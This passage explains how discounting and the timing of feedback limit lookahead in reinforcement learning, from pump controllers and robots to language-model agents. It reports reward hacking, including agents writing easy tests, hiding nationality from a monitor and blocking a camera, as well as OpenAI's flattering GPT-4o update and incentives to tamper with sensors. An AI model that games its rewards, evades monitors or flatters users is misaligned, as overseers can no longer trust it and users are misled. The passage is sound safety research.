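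The records can't show that different treatments would have saved anyone. Doctors give stronger treatment to patients who are getting worse, so a treatment can appear harmful because the patients who received it were already deteriorating. Fatemi and colleagues leave the question of causation to future work. They also note that the networks probably extrapolate to treatments that are rare in the data, and that they did not test the method at another hospital or ask doctors to review its advice. Some recorded deaths also followed a decision to stop treatment, so whether a death counts as "unavoidable" depends partly on what doctors and patients chose.

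The records covered at most 72 hours, or 18 steps, and even a discount of 0.99 would have left 83% of the weight at the end. The study therefore does not show that a network can learn an undiscounted risk over hundreds of steps, as a designer with a slow hazard might need. It does suggest that giving the safety critic longer steps than the controller would make the problem easier. If the pump's critic makes one prediction for every 50 control steps, the breakdown is only 10 predictions away, but the critic then has to approve 50 steps at a time.

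### Predicting failure within a fixed window

Another way to remove the discount is to predict whether the system will fail within the next H steps, as Lipton and colleagues' fear model does. Ju, Peters and Arenz's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot. After each run, their program labels each state unsafe if the robot fell within the next H steps, and safe otherwise.

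Ju and colleagues multiply the weight of each unsafe example by 0.95 for every step before the fall, because the link between a state and a much later fall is less certain. This does less harm than discounting the prediction itself. If every run through a state ends in a fall 25 steps later, the correct prediction is still 100%. But if only half of them do, each unsafe example counts 0.28 times as much as a safe one, and with these weights alone the predicted risk is 22% instead of 50%. They also draw 80% of the training examples from a separate store of unsafe states, which raises the prediction again.

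Five networks make the prediction, and the program averages the most pessimistic ones. It then corrects the robot's proposed action u₀ as little as possible. Near u₀, it approximates the effect of the action on predicted safety by a straight line, which turns the safety condition into a·u ≥ c. Here a is the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest, and c is the required level. If u₀ violates the condition, the corrected action is approximately

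u = u₀ + a(c − a·u₀)/‖a‖².

The full formula makes the correction slightly weaker when the networks disagree. The program also trains the policy to propose actions close to the corrected ones, so that the robot needs fewer corrections over time.

Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it with random errors in its actions, with sudden pushes and on uneven ground. It completed more runs than an ordinary agent or one with a safety layer that looks only one step ahead. They also compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, in the tests with pushes.

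| Result with pushes | New critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall, flat ground | 30 steps | 12 steps |
| Average warning before a fall, uneven ground | 25 steps | 17 steps |
| Unsafe runs that it classed as safe, flat ground | 8% | 17% |
| Safe runs that it classed as unsafe, flat ground | 7% | 2% |

At 50 steps a second, 30 steps is 0.6 seconds. The new critic gives earlier warnings and misses fewer falls but raises more false alarms.

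The researchers trained critics with windows of H = 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. The one-step critic missed falls that developed over several steps. Longer windows caught more of these, but the 50-step critic intervened so often that the robot earned less reward and sometimes completed fewer runs. A window of 25 steps, or half a second, was the best compromise. However, the paper's list of settings gives H = 5, so it is unclear which window produced the other results.

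Ju and colleagues attribute the over-caution to noisier labels and to critics that fit their training conditions too closely. Both problems would probably be worse with a 500-step window. But a short window has the same fault as a short fear radius, because with H = 25 the program labels a pump that is bound to fail as safe for its first 475 steps.

### Correcting for the discount

Discounting can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to reach a target without entering an unsafe state. One example is a warehouse vehicle driving to a loading dock among workers. The agent should keep costs low while succeeding with at least a required probability p.

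In the simplest version, the agent's value is 1 at the target, 0 in unsafe states, and γ times the average value of the next state everywhere else. A success after T steps therefore counts for only γᵀ. This makes the value a lower bound on the probability of success, but it can be far below the true probability.

Suppose the vehicle reaches the dock safely 90% of the time, half of these times after 50 steps and half after 200. With γ = 0.99, the average discount on a success is

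φ = (0.605 + 0.134)/2 ≈ 0.37,

so the estimated probability of success is 0.9 × 0.37, or 33%. If the designer requires 50%, the agent wrongly concludes that it has to improve and may waste energy on arriving sooner.

Pan and colleagues correct this by dividing the estimate by φ, which they call the compensation factor. In the example, this gives 0.33/0.37, or 90%. A separate network learns φ from successful runs, where the number of steps remaining until the target is known. The full method uses a different recursion with a denser training signal, for which the correction is only approximate. The correction also removes the guarantee, since an error in φ can make the estimate too high.

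On a small grid world, the correction brought the estimates much closer to the true probabilities. On simulated robots, agents with the correction had lower costs while still reaching the target often enough.

The same division could in principle correct a safety critic's risk estimate. The discounted risk of the 500-step pump is 0.66%, and the average discount on a breakdown is also 0.66%, so dividing one by the other gives the correct 100%. Pan and colleagues did not test this. The division would also magnify errors, turning an error of 0.1 percentage points in the critic's estimate into an error of about 15 percentage points in the corrected risk.

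When a task has a safe end, it is safer to estimate the probability of success than the probability of failure. Discounting lowers either estimate, which makes the agent too cautious if it is estimating success and too bold if it is estimating failure.

### Limits on discounted cost

Many safe-learning methods set a limit on expected cost instead of filtering individual actions. The agent maximises its reward subject to

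E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b,

where c is the cost at each step and b is the limit. A designer might set the cost of a failure to 1 and b to 0.01, intending to allow a 1% risk. At γ = 0.99, running the pump fast from the first step has an expected cost of 0.0066. The limit therefore allows a certain breakdown.

The same limit can also allow quick failures late in the run, because the discount counts from the start. A crash that is certain to happen at step 459 or later satisfies the limit, even if the agent makes the fatal mistake only one step before. Recovery RL's filter avoids this problem by rechecking the risk at every step. For tasks that end, the designer can also set the cost discount to 1 and leave the reward discount unchanged.

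### Limits on peak cost

A *peak-cost* constraint limits the highest cost that the agent incurs at any step, regardless of when that step occurs. A single severe violation therefore breaks the constraint even if all the other steps are low-cost and the total stays low.

The learned version can bring the discount back. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the peak with

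Q(s, a) = (1−γ)c(s) + γ max{c(s), E[V(s′)]},

where V(s′) is the estimated peak from the next state onwards. If the cost is zero until a breakdown with a cost of 1 after 500 steps, each update backwards multiplies the estimate by γ. At γ = 0.99, the estimated peak is again 0.0066. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that tasks with a fixed end can use γ = 1, which removes this error.

The formula also averages over random outcomes, so it measures the true peak only when outcomes are certain. In one of their examples, the agent can stop, with a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The limit on the estimated peak is 0.4. An agent that stops with probability p at each step has an estimated peak of (1−p)/2, so it meets the limit if p is at least 0.2. But at p = 0.2 it continues on the first step four times out of five, incurring a cost of 0.5 each time.

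They use this example to show that the common method of adjusting a penalty's weight until the agent complies can fail. With γ = 0.9, continuing forever returns 80, stopping immediately returns 4, and the best permitted mixture returns 25.7. The penalised agent prefers to continue forever when the weight is below 152 and to stop immediately when it is above 152, and no weight makes it choose the mixture.

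Their own method trains the policy to reduce the peak when its excess over the limit is larger than a scaled-down measure of lost reward, and to increase the reward otherwise, instead of adding the two objectives together. They prove that the estimated peak exceeds the limit by at most ε if the scaling factor is at least 1/((1−γ)ε), which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. In a simulated cart task with altered gravity, the method kept the peak cost at zero, while a standard method with a limit on total cost exceeded the threshold. In the other test, a running robot incurred a cost for using too much torque at the current step, so the cost was not delayed.

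### Simulating a safe way back

A designer who knows how the system moves can check safety by simulation, as one version of Oh and colleagues' driving filter does. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train a backup policy to bring the system quickly into a small *base set* of states where a simple controller can provably keep it safe forever. At each step, the program simulates the backup policy and limits the agent to actions that leave a safe route to the base set.

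They compared this with two standard methods that limit expected cost. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to stay in its lane even though the path it was supposed to follow left the lane. The new method kept the vehicle safe in 100% of 10,000 test runs, compared with 30% and 64% for the standard methods. Leaving the lane takes little time, so discounting is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

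This approach is useful for slow hazards because it requires reaching the base set. A simulation that only checks for failures has to run for 500 steps to reveal the pump's breakdown. If the base set contains only pumps that have never run fast, a much shorter simulation is enough, because a damaged pump can never return to it. The designer must know which states are safe forever and have a model that tracks the damage, but does not need to know how long the failure takes.

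## Language models: discounted outcomes, step rewards and foresighted approval

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models that reason at length in writing or carry out tasks with software tools. The designer must first decide what counts as a step. In written reasoning, a step is usually one *token*, a word or piece of a word. In tool use, it is often a *turn*, in which the model writes something, calls a tool and reads the result. At γ = 0.99, the discount horizon is 100 steps, which is about the length of a short paragraph if steps are tokens, but longer than most of the tasks described below if steps are turns.

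Many projects set γ to 1, which works because each attempt has a maximum length. But other settings also limit the lookahead, so a slow failure can still go unnoticed.

### Limits that remain when γ is 1

PPO, the algorithm from the lava experiment, trains a second network to estimate the value V of each state. At each step it computes a prediction error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and it judges an action by the errors that follow:

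Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The weight λ is a separate setting between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, and a mistake leads to a failure 100 tokens later. If the value network doesn't predict the failure before it happens, the whole prediction error appears at the failure, and the mistake receives only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the blame. If the network's estimate instead falls fully at the mistake, the error appears there and λ makes no difference. Setting λ to 1 assigns the mistake full blame in both cases, but it also includes all the random variation between the mistake and the failure, which makes learning noisier.

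Other projects do without a value network. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task and the program compares their total rewards. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, give the formula as

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

Every token in an attempt receives the same A, so a failure at the end counts as much against the first decision as against the last. However, dividing by the standard deviation weakens large penalties for rare failures. Suppose a careful method earns 1.0, while a hasty one earns 1.1 but has a 1% chance of failing and earning −P instead. The careful method earns more on average if P is above about 9.

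In a group of four hasty and four careful attempts, there is a 96% chance that none fails, in which case each hasty attempt scores +1 and each careful one −1. If one attempt fails, it scores about −2.6 and the others about +0.4 for any large P, whether 1,000 or a million. Averaged over many groups, the hasty method scores far higher, so no penalty makes training favour the careful one. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the size of the penalty. Ma and colleagues do this when comparing turns, but not when comparing whole attempts.

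Events after an attempt ends also have no weight in its reward. If a coding agent's attempt ends when its program passes the tests, a fault that appears after a month of use doesn't affect the reward. If a person rates an answer as soon as they read it, the rating reflects only the consequences they foresee.

### Discounting the correct answer

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, gave each reward its own discount factor. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO to solve mathematics problems through long written reasoning. The model received a reward for a correct answer at the end, adjusted for length, and a penalty on each token of repeated text. With λ = 1, they calculated the advantage as

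Aₜ = (sum over all rewards m and delays l of γₘˡ × r_{m,t+l}) − V(sₜ),

where γₘ is the discount factor for reward m. The table shows accuracy on two sets of test questions.

| Discount on correctness | Discount on repetition | MATH-500 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 25.7% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 24.5% |
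| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 15.6% |

Training with the correctness reward discounted at 0.99 per token left the model worse than before on both tests. At that setting, a useful idea 1,000 tokens before the answer receives 0.004% of the reward. Even a discount factor of 0.999, which gives a horizon of 1,000 tokens, left accuracy on TheoremQA below its starting level.

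Models trained with a lower discount factor on correctness also abandoned approaches sooner. Yeo and colleagues measured this by counting how often the word "alternatively" appeared in the reasoning. They suggest that the reward reached too few tokens before the answer, so the model undervalued the steps that led to it. The word count is a rough measure. The explanation fits the loss of accuracy, but they did not test it separately.

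Discounting the repetition penalty but not the correctness reward improved accuracy on MATH-500. Repetition is a fault in particular tokens, and a low discount factor concentrates the penalty near those tokens. A designer can therefore discount a penalty for an immediate fault without discounting late outcomes.

The closest thing to a delayed failure in this experiment was running out of space before giving an answer. The penalty for this came only at the end, long after the model had started down an unproductive path. Yeo and colleagues report that a higher discount factor made the penalty more effective, as expected, since a higher factor shrinks delayed penalties less.

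### When discounting leaves accuracy unchanged

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used a discount to shorten reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and left a separate reward for correct formatting undiscounted. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used 22% fewer tokens on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Its accuracy on MATH was 64.6%, compared with 64.8% without the discount, and its accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 91.1%.

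Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO, so every token in an attempt received the same credit, and the discount only made long attempts worth less than short ones. In Yeo and colleagues' PPO experiment, by contrast, early tokens received less credit than late ones within the same attempt.

To protect accuracy, they also considered only settings of γ that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and picked the one with the shortest answers. Their theory explains why such a setting can exist. For any finite set of policies, if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one with the shortest answers among those most likely to succeed. This is Blackwell optimality applied to tasks with a single reward for success. In another test with a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened the answers more but could reduce accuracy.

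How close to 1 is close enough depends on what the extra tokens achieve. Suppose a 200-token check raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 95%. The model gains from checking only if

0.95 × γ²⁰⁰ > 0.90,

which requires γ above 0.99973. At 0.999 the check reduces the discounted reward from 0.90 to 0.78, so the model learns to skip it. If a check prevents a failure that the training reward doesn't measure at all, any γ below 1 discourages it. Choosing γ by accuracy, as Ayoub and colleagues did, would not reveal the loss of such a check.

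### A tax on extra turns

Ma and colleagues studied agents that complete everyday tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of applications. In one of their examples, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm and disable two others. The task comes with automatic checks of the final state, such as whether the alarm is set for the right time. ProCredit reruns these checks after every turn and calculates Φ, the share that the agent has passed. Each turn then earns

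rₜ = 0.5 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

and a fully successful attempt earns another 1 at the end. A turn that undoes earlier work loses reward immediately.

The program scores each turn partly by the discounted rewards from that turn onwards. Ma and colleagues prove that inserting a turn that changes nothing multiplies the credit each earlier turn gets from later rewards by γ. They call this loss a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, one added turn removes 5% of the credit and ten remove about 40%. The tax is the same whether the agent wasted those turns or used them to read a file before changing it.

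They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, with three runs for each setting, and measured the share of test tasks completed.

| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The results for the 9-billion-parameter model show where the losses occurred.

| Task difficulty | Average turns, γ = 0.95 | Average turns, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 |
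|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0 | 16.4 | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| Medium | 18.0 | 21.5 | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Hard | 24.1 | 31.2 | 9.8% | 19.4% |

The discounted agent took fewer turns at every level and completed half as many hard tasks. Ma and colleagues say that success on easy tasks hardly changed, which is true of the smallest model but not of this one.

They also examined groups in which every attempt succeeded. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the figure fell to between 5% and 16%. Discounting only these groups lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate to 73.6%, about halfway between the two main settings. A preference for short successes therefore explains part of the loss.

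This is good evidence that a seemingly mild discount can lead a model to skip necessary work. It is weaker evidence about slow hazards, because attempts lasted at most 50 turns and the automatic checks covered everything that counted as success. A harmful side effect that no check covers would not affect the reward even without discounting (γ = 1).

### Progress rewards that change the objective

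*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for longer tasks. For each task, a program first generates a complete correct answer, such as a clean sales database, and then damages the files given to the agent. Because the program has a record of every correct intermediate state, it can give the agent's work a grade Φ from 0 to 1 after each turn. A later stage earns no more credit than the weakest stage it depends on, so a correct total calculated from a wrong table earns nothing.

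Progress changes have a weight of 0.25, and a successful submission earns 1. With no discount, the changes add up to the final grade, so the total reward is

R = (1 if the agent succeeds, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ_final.

Potential-based shaping sets the final potential to zero so that the best policy stays the same. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential, and explain that their reward may therefore change the best policy. If the final potential were zero, all failed attempts would again earn the same total, and GRPO would learn nothing from a group without a success. If the model succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts per task, 66% of groups contain no success.

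Any successful attempt still earns more than any failed one, since a success earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. But the reward can favour a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and its failures are 90% complete, while another succeeds 20% of the time and achieves nothing when it fails. The first earns

0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33

on average, and the second earns 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

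Ma and colleagues also keep the final potential. They prove that the best policies stay the same if some policy can complete the task with certainty, and they note that this fails for tasks the agent can't always complete. A designer who adds a failure penalty has to make it larger to offset the leftover reward. With Hu and colleagues' weights, an agent that finishes all the graded work but causes a disaster that invalidates the submission could still earn 0.25, so the penalty has to exceed 0.25 to make the disaster worse than doing nothing.

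In both projects, the agent gets more reward only by making more progress, so it lacks the incentive that made the phone-app agent prolong its runs. In an ablation, Hu and colleagues instead gave the agent the full grade Φ as its reward after every turn and set γ to 0.

| Training of a 9-billion-parameter model | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6% |
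| Reward for success only | 0.25 | 6% |
| Full grade every turn, γ = 0 | 0.29 | 6% |
| Change in grade plus success, γ = 1 | 0.29 | 11% |

When the agent received the full grade every turn, more attempts ran out of space before it submitted anything. Hu and colleagues attribute this to rewarding good states repeatedly without crediting the earlier actions that led to them. But the comparison changed both the reward and the discount, so it can't isolate the effect of γ. The test also had only 18 tasks, so the difference between 6% and 11% is one task.

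### "Dense" can mean detailed

Language-model researchers sometimes call a reward dense because it gives partial credit, even if it arrives only once. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, where an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. The dense reward combined partial scores for the rules and preferences the plan satisfied. The semi-sparse reward gave credit for each kind of requirement only if the plan met all the requirements of that kind. The sparse reward gave credit only for full success, and a staged reward moved from dense to sparse during training.

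| Reward | Success, 1.5 billion parameters | Success, 3 billion | Success, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Staging worked best for the two smaller models and the dense reward for the largest. But the dense reward made the largest model worse at answering questions on other subjects. Its average accuracy on those questions was 36.7%, compared with 41.9% before reinforcement learning and 42.9% with the semi-sparse reward.

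All four rewards score the finished itinerary, so none of them gives the agent feedback earlier or shortens its lookahead. The experiment is evidence about how detailed a final score should be, but it does not test discounting or show that frequent rewards make an agent short-sighted. A reader who sees that a language model had "dense rewards" first needs to know whether it received them during the attempt or only at the end.

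### Penalising a known bad action

Where designers can recognise a dangerous action, they can penalise the model as soon as it takes one. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) does this for agents that run commands on a computer or deal with customers. It checks each action against a fixed set of rules. If the agent deletes important files, for example, it penalises the tokens of that command. It standardises these penalties separately from the reward for success before combining the two, so that neither dominates.

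On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the penalty reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, in a comparison of five training runs with it and five without. Success rates were 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The penalised agents also took about three times as many productive actions, so they did not avoid harm by doing less.

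The reward for success was essential. In another test, models trained with only the penalty learned to do nothing, and their success rate fell to zero in every run. Li and Shi also advise against penalising a lack of progress, because the agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all.

As with a penalty on the pump's first fast step, neither γ nor λ can shrink this penalty much. But someone has to write the rule, and a rule against deleting files doesn't cover a program that slowly corrupts them.

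### Ratings given before the consequences

When the reward comes from human ratings, the timing of the rating can limit lookahead more than γ does. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

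A user can like a flattering answer today and regret acting on it next month. The thumbs-up records only the first reaction, and if the regret never enters the training data, changing the discount factor cannot make the model account for it. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example of feedback that came too early. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of timing alone, and the episode is not evidence that a discount caused the flattery.

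Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the timing of feedback more directly in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They argue that a person who rates advice immediately must predict how it will turn out, and that the model can learn to improve this prediction instead of the outcome. For example, a shopping assistant might earn a good rating by implying that a product has a feature it lacks. In their method, the evaluator rates the advice after seeing a simulation of what happens when the user follows it.

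They applied this to advice about purchases, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on ratings given after the simulation served users better than models trained on immediate ratings, in simulated tests and in evaluations by people. The comparison changed what the evaluator knew and did not vary γ, so it supports collecting feedback later, or simulating the delay, as a separate remedy from discounting less. For a slow hazard, the simulation has to run long enough to include the failure and predict it correctly.

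### Short lookahead as a safeguard

The remedies so far have lengthened the agent's lookahead. But an agent that takes late rewards into account can also learn to prepare, many steps in advance, to obtain rewards it shouldn't get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing this incentive by training each step separately. They define a *multi-step reward hack* as an undesired strategy whose high return depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

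Ordinary training favours an action for its immediate reward plus the expected rewards that follow. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, favours the action that maximises

r_immediate(s, a) + r_approval(s, a).

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model. The formula includes no later rewards, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0, but the agent can still learn to plan ahead because the overseer approves of useful preparation.

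The approval must not depend on what happens after the agent acts. Otherwise, an action that successfully tampered with a later evaluation could earn approval for the good result. The overseer may use a lot of resources to make a forecast, and Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and whole research projects as possibilities. A simulation of consequences like the one in *RLHS* also seems to fit, provided it doesn't use the agent's real results.

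They tested MONA in three small environments built to tempt an agent into a multi-step hack.

| Task | Multi-step hack | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write the program | Write correct tests that are too simple, then pass them easily | Write varied tests that represent the problem |
| Review a loan application, then accept or reject it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the notes, where a monitor misses it, and use it in the decision | Leave out nationality and decide without it |
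| Score with blocks in a grid world watched by a camera | Block the camera, then score twice | Score with one block |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had only two steps. The grid world used much simpler agents but allowed longer sequences. In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning produced the hack and MONA did not.

In the programming task, the agent first wrote tests, then wrote a program to pass them. The first step earned a reward for valid and correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, easy tests earned extra credit because they were easier to pass in the second step. Over ten runs, the measured reward rose while performance on a separate set of high-quality tests stayed low. Under MONA, the first step received no credit for success at the second. MONA agents had lower measured rewards, but their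 programs did much better on the high-quality tests.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that more accurate approval improved the agent, although even noisy approval could work well. When they let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return even though the agent still optimised only one step at a time, so restricting approval is as important as using a low discount factor.

### What short lookahead costs

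An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a move the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they judged the risks from those systems too limited to justify this drawback. They developed it for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

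It also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the current approval. The agent can gain from a single misleading action, such as a flattering answer, and from persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence states and rewards after the current step. Their proof covers only what training rewards, so a model might still carry out a multi-step hack for some other reason, such as a tendency it acquired earlier.

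For slow hazards, the main objection is that the agent, like one taught by a human trainer with γ = 0, can't learn about a danger that the overseer misses. If the overseer knows that running the pump fast ruins it, approval only has to be more than 0.2 higher for a slow step than for a fast one to keep the controller running slowly. If the overseer doesn't know about the damage, the controller runs the pump fast, however large the penalty at the breakdown.

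An ordinary agent with enough lookahead could discover the danger by breaking pumps in training. An agent trained with MONA can't learn this way, which is a disadvantage if failures happen during training and are minor enough to repeat. If the failure happens only after training ends, the ordinary agent doesn't learn about it either, and both methods depend on the designer's foresight.

Letting the overseer learn from breakdowns would help with the pump but could weaken the protection against hacking. If the overseer adjusts its approval based on how the agent's own actions turn out, outcomes influence the agent's reward again. The overseer could more safely learn from records of pumps run by other people or controllers, because the agent can't influence those records.

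Whether a longer lookahead or one-step training is better depends on where the danger comes from. Pump wear is accidental and the agent has no reason to conceal it, and experience of breakdowns makes the agent safer. If the agent can disable the sensor that reports breakdowns, a longer lookahead also gives it a reason to do so. Keeping the sensor out of the agent's reach lets the engineer train on reported breakdowns without rewarding tampering. Where that is impossible, one-step training removes the reward for disabling the sensor before a breakdown, but the overseer has to recognise the slow damage.

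Farquhar and colleagues warn that very long or consequential single steps are also hard to evaluate. If an agent writes a whole control program in one turn, γ = 0 prevents it from gaining credit for later turns, but the overseer still has to notice a fault that might take 500 pump steps to cause a breakdown.
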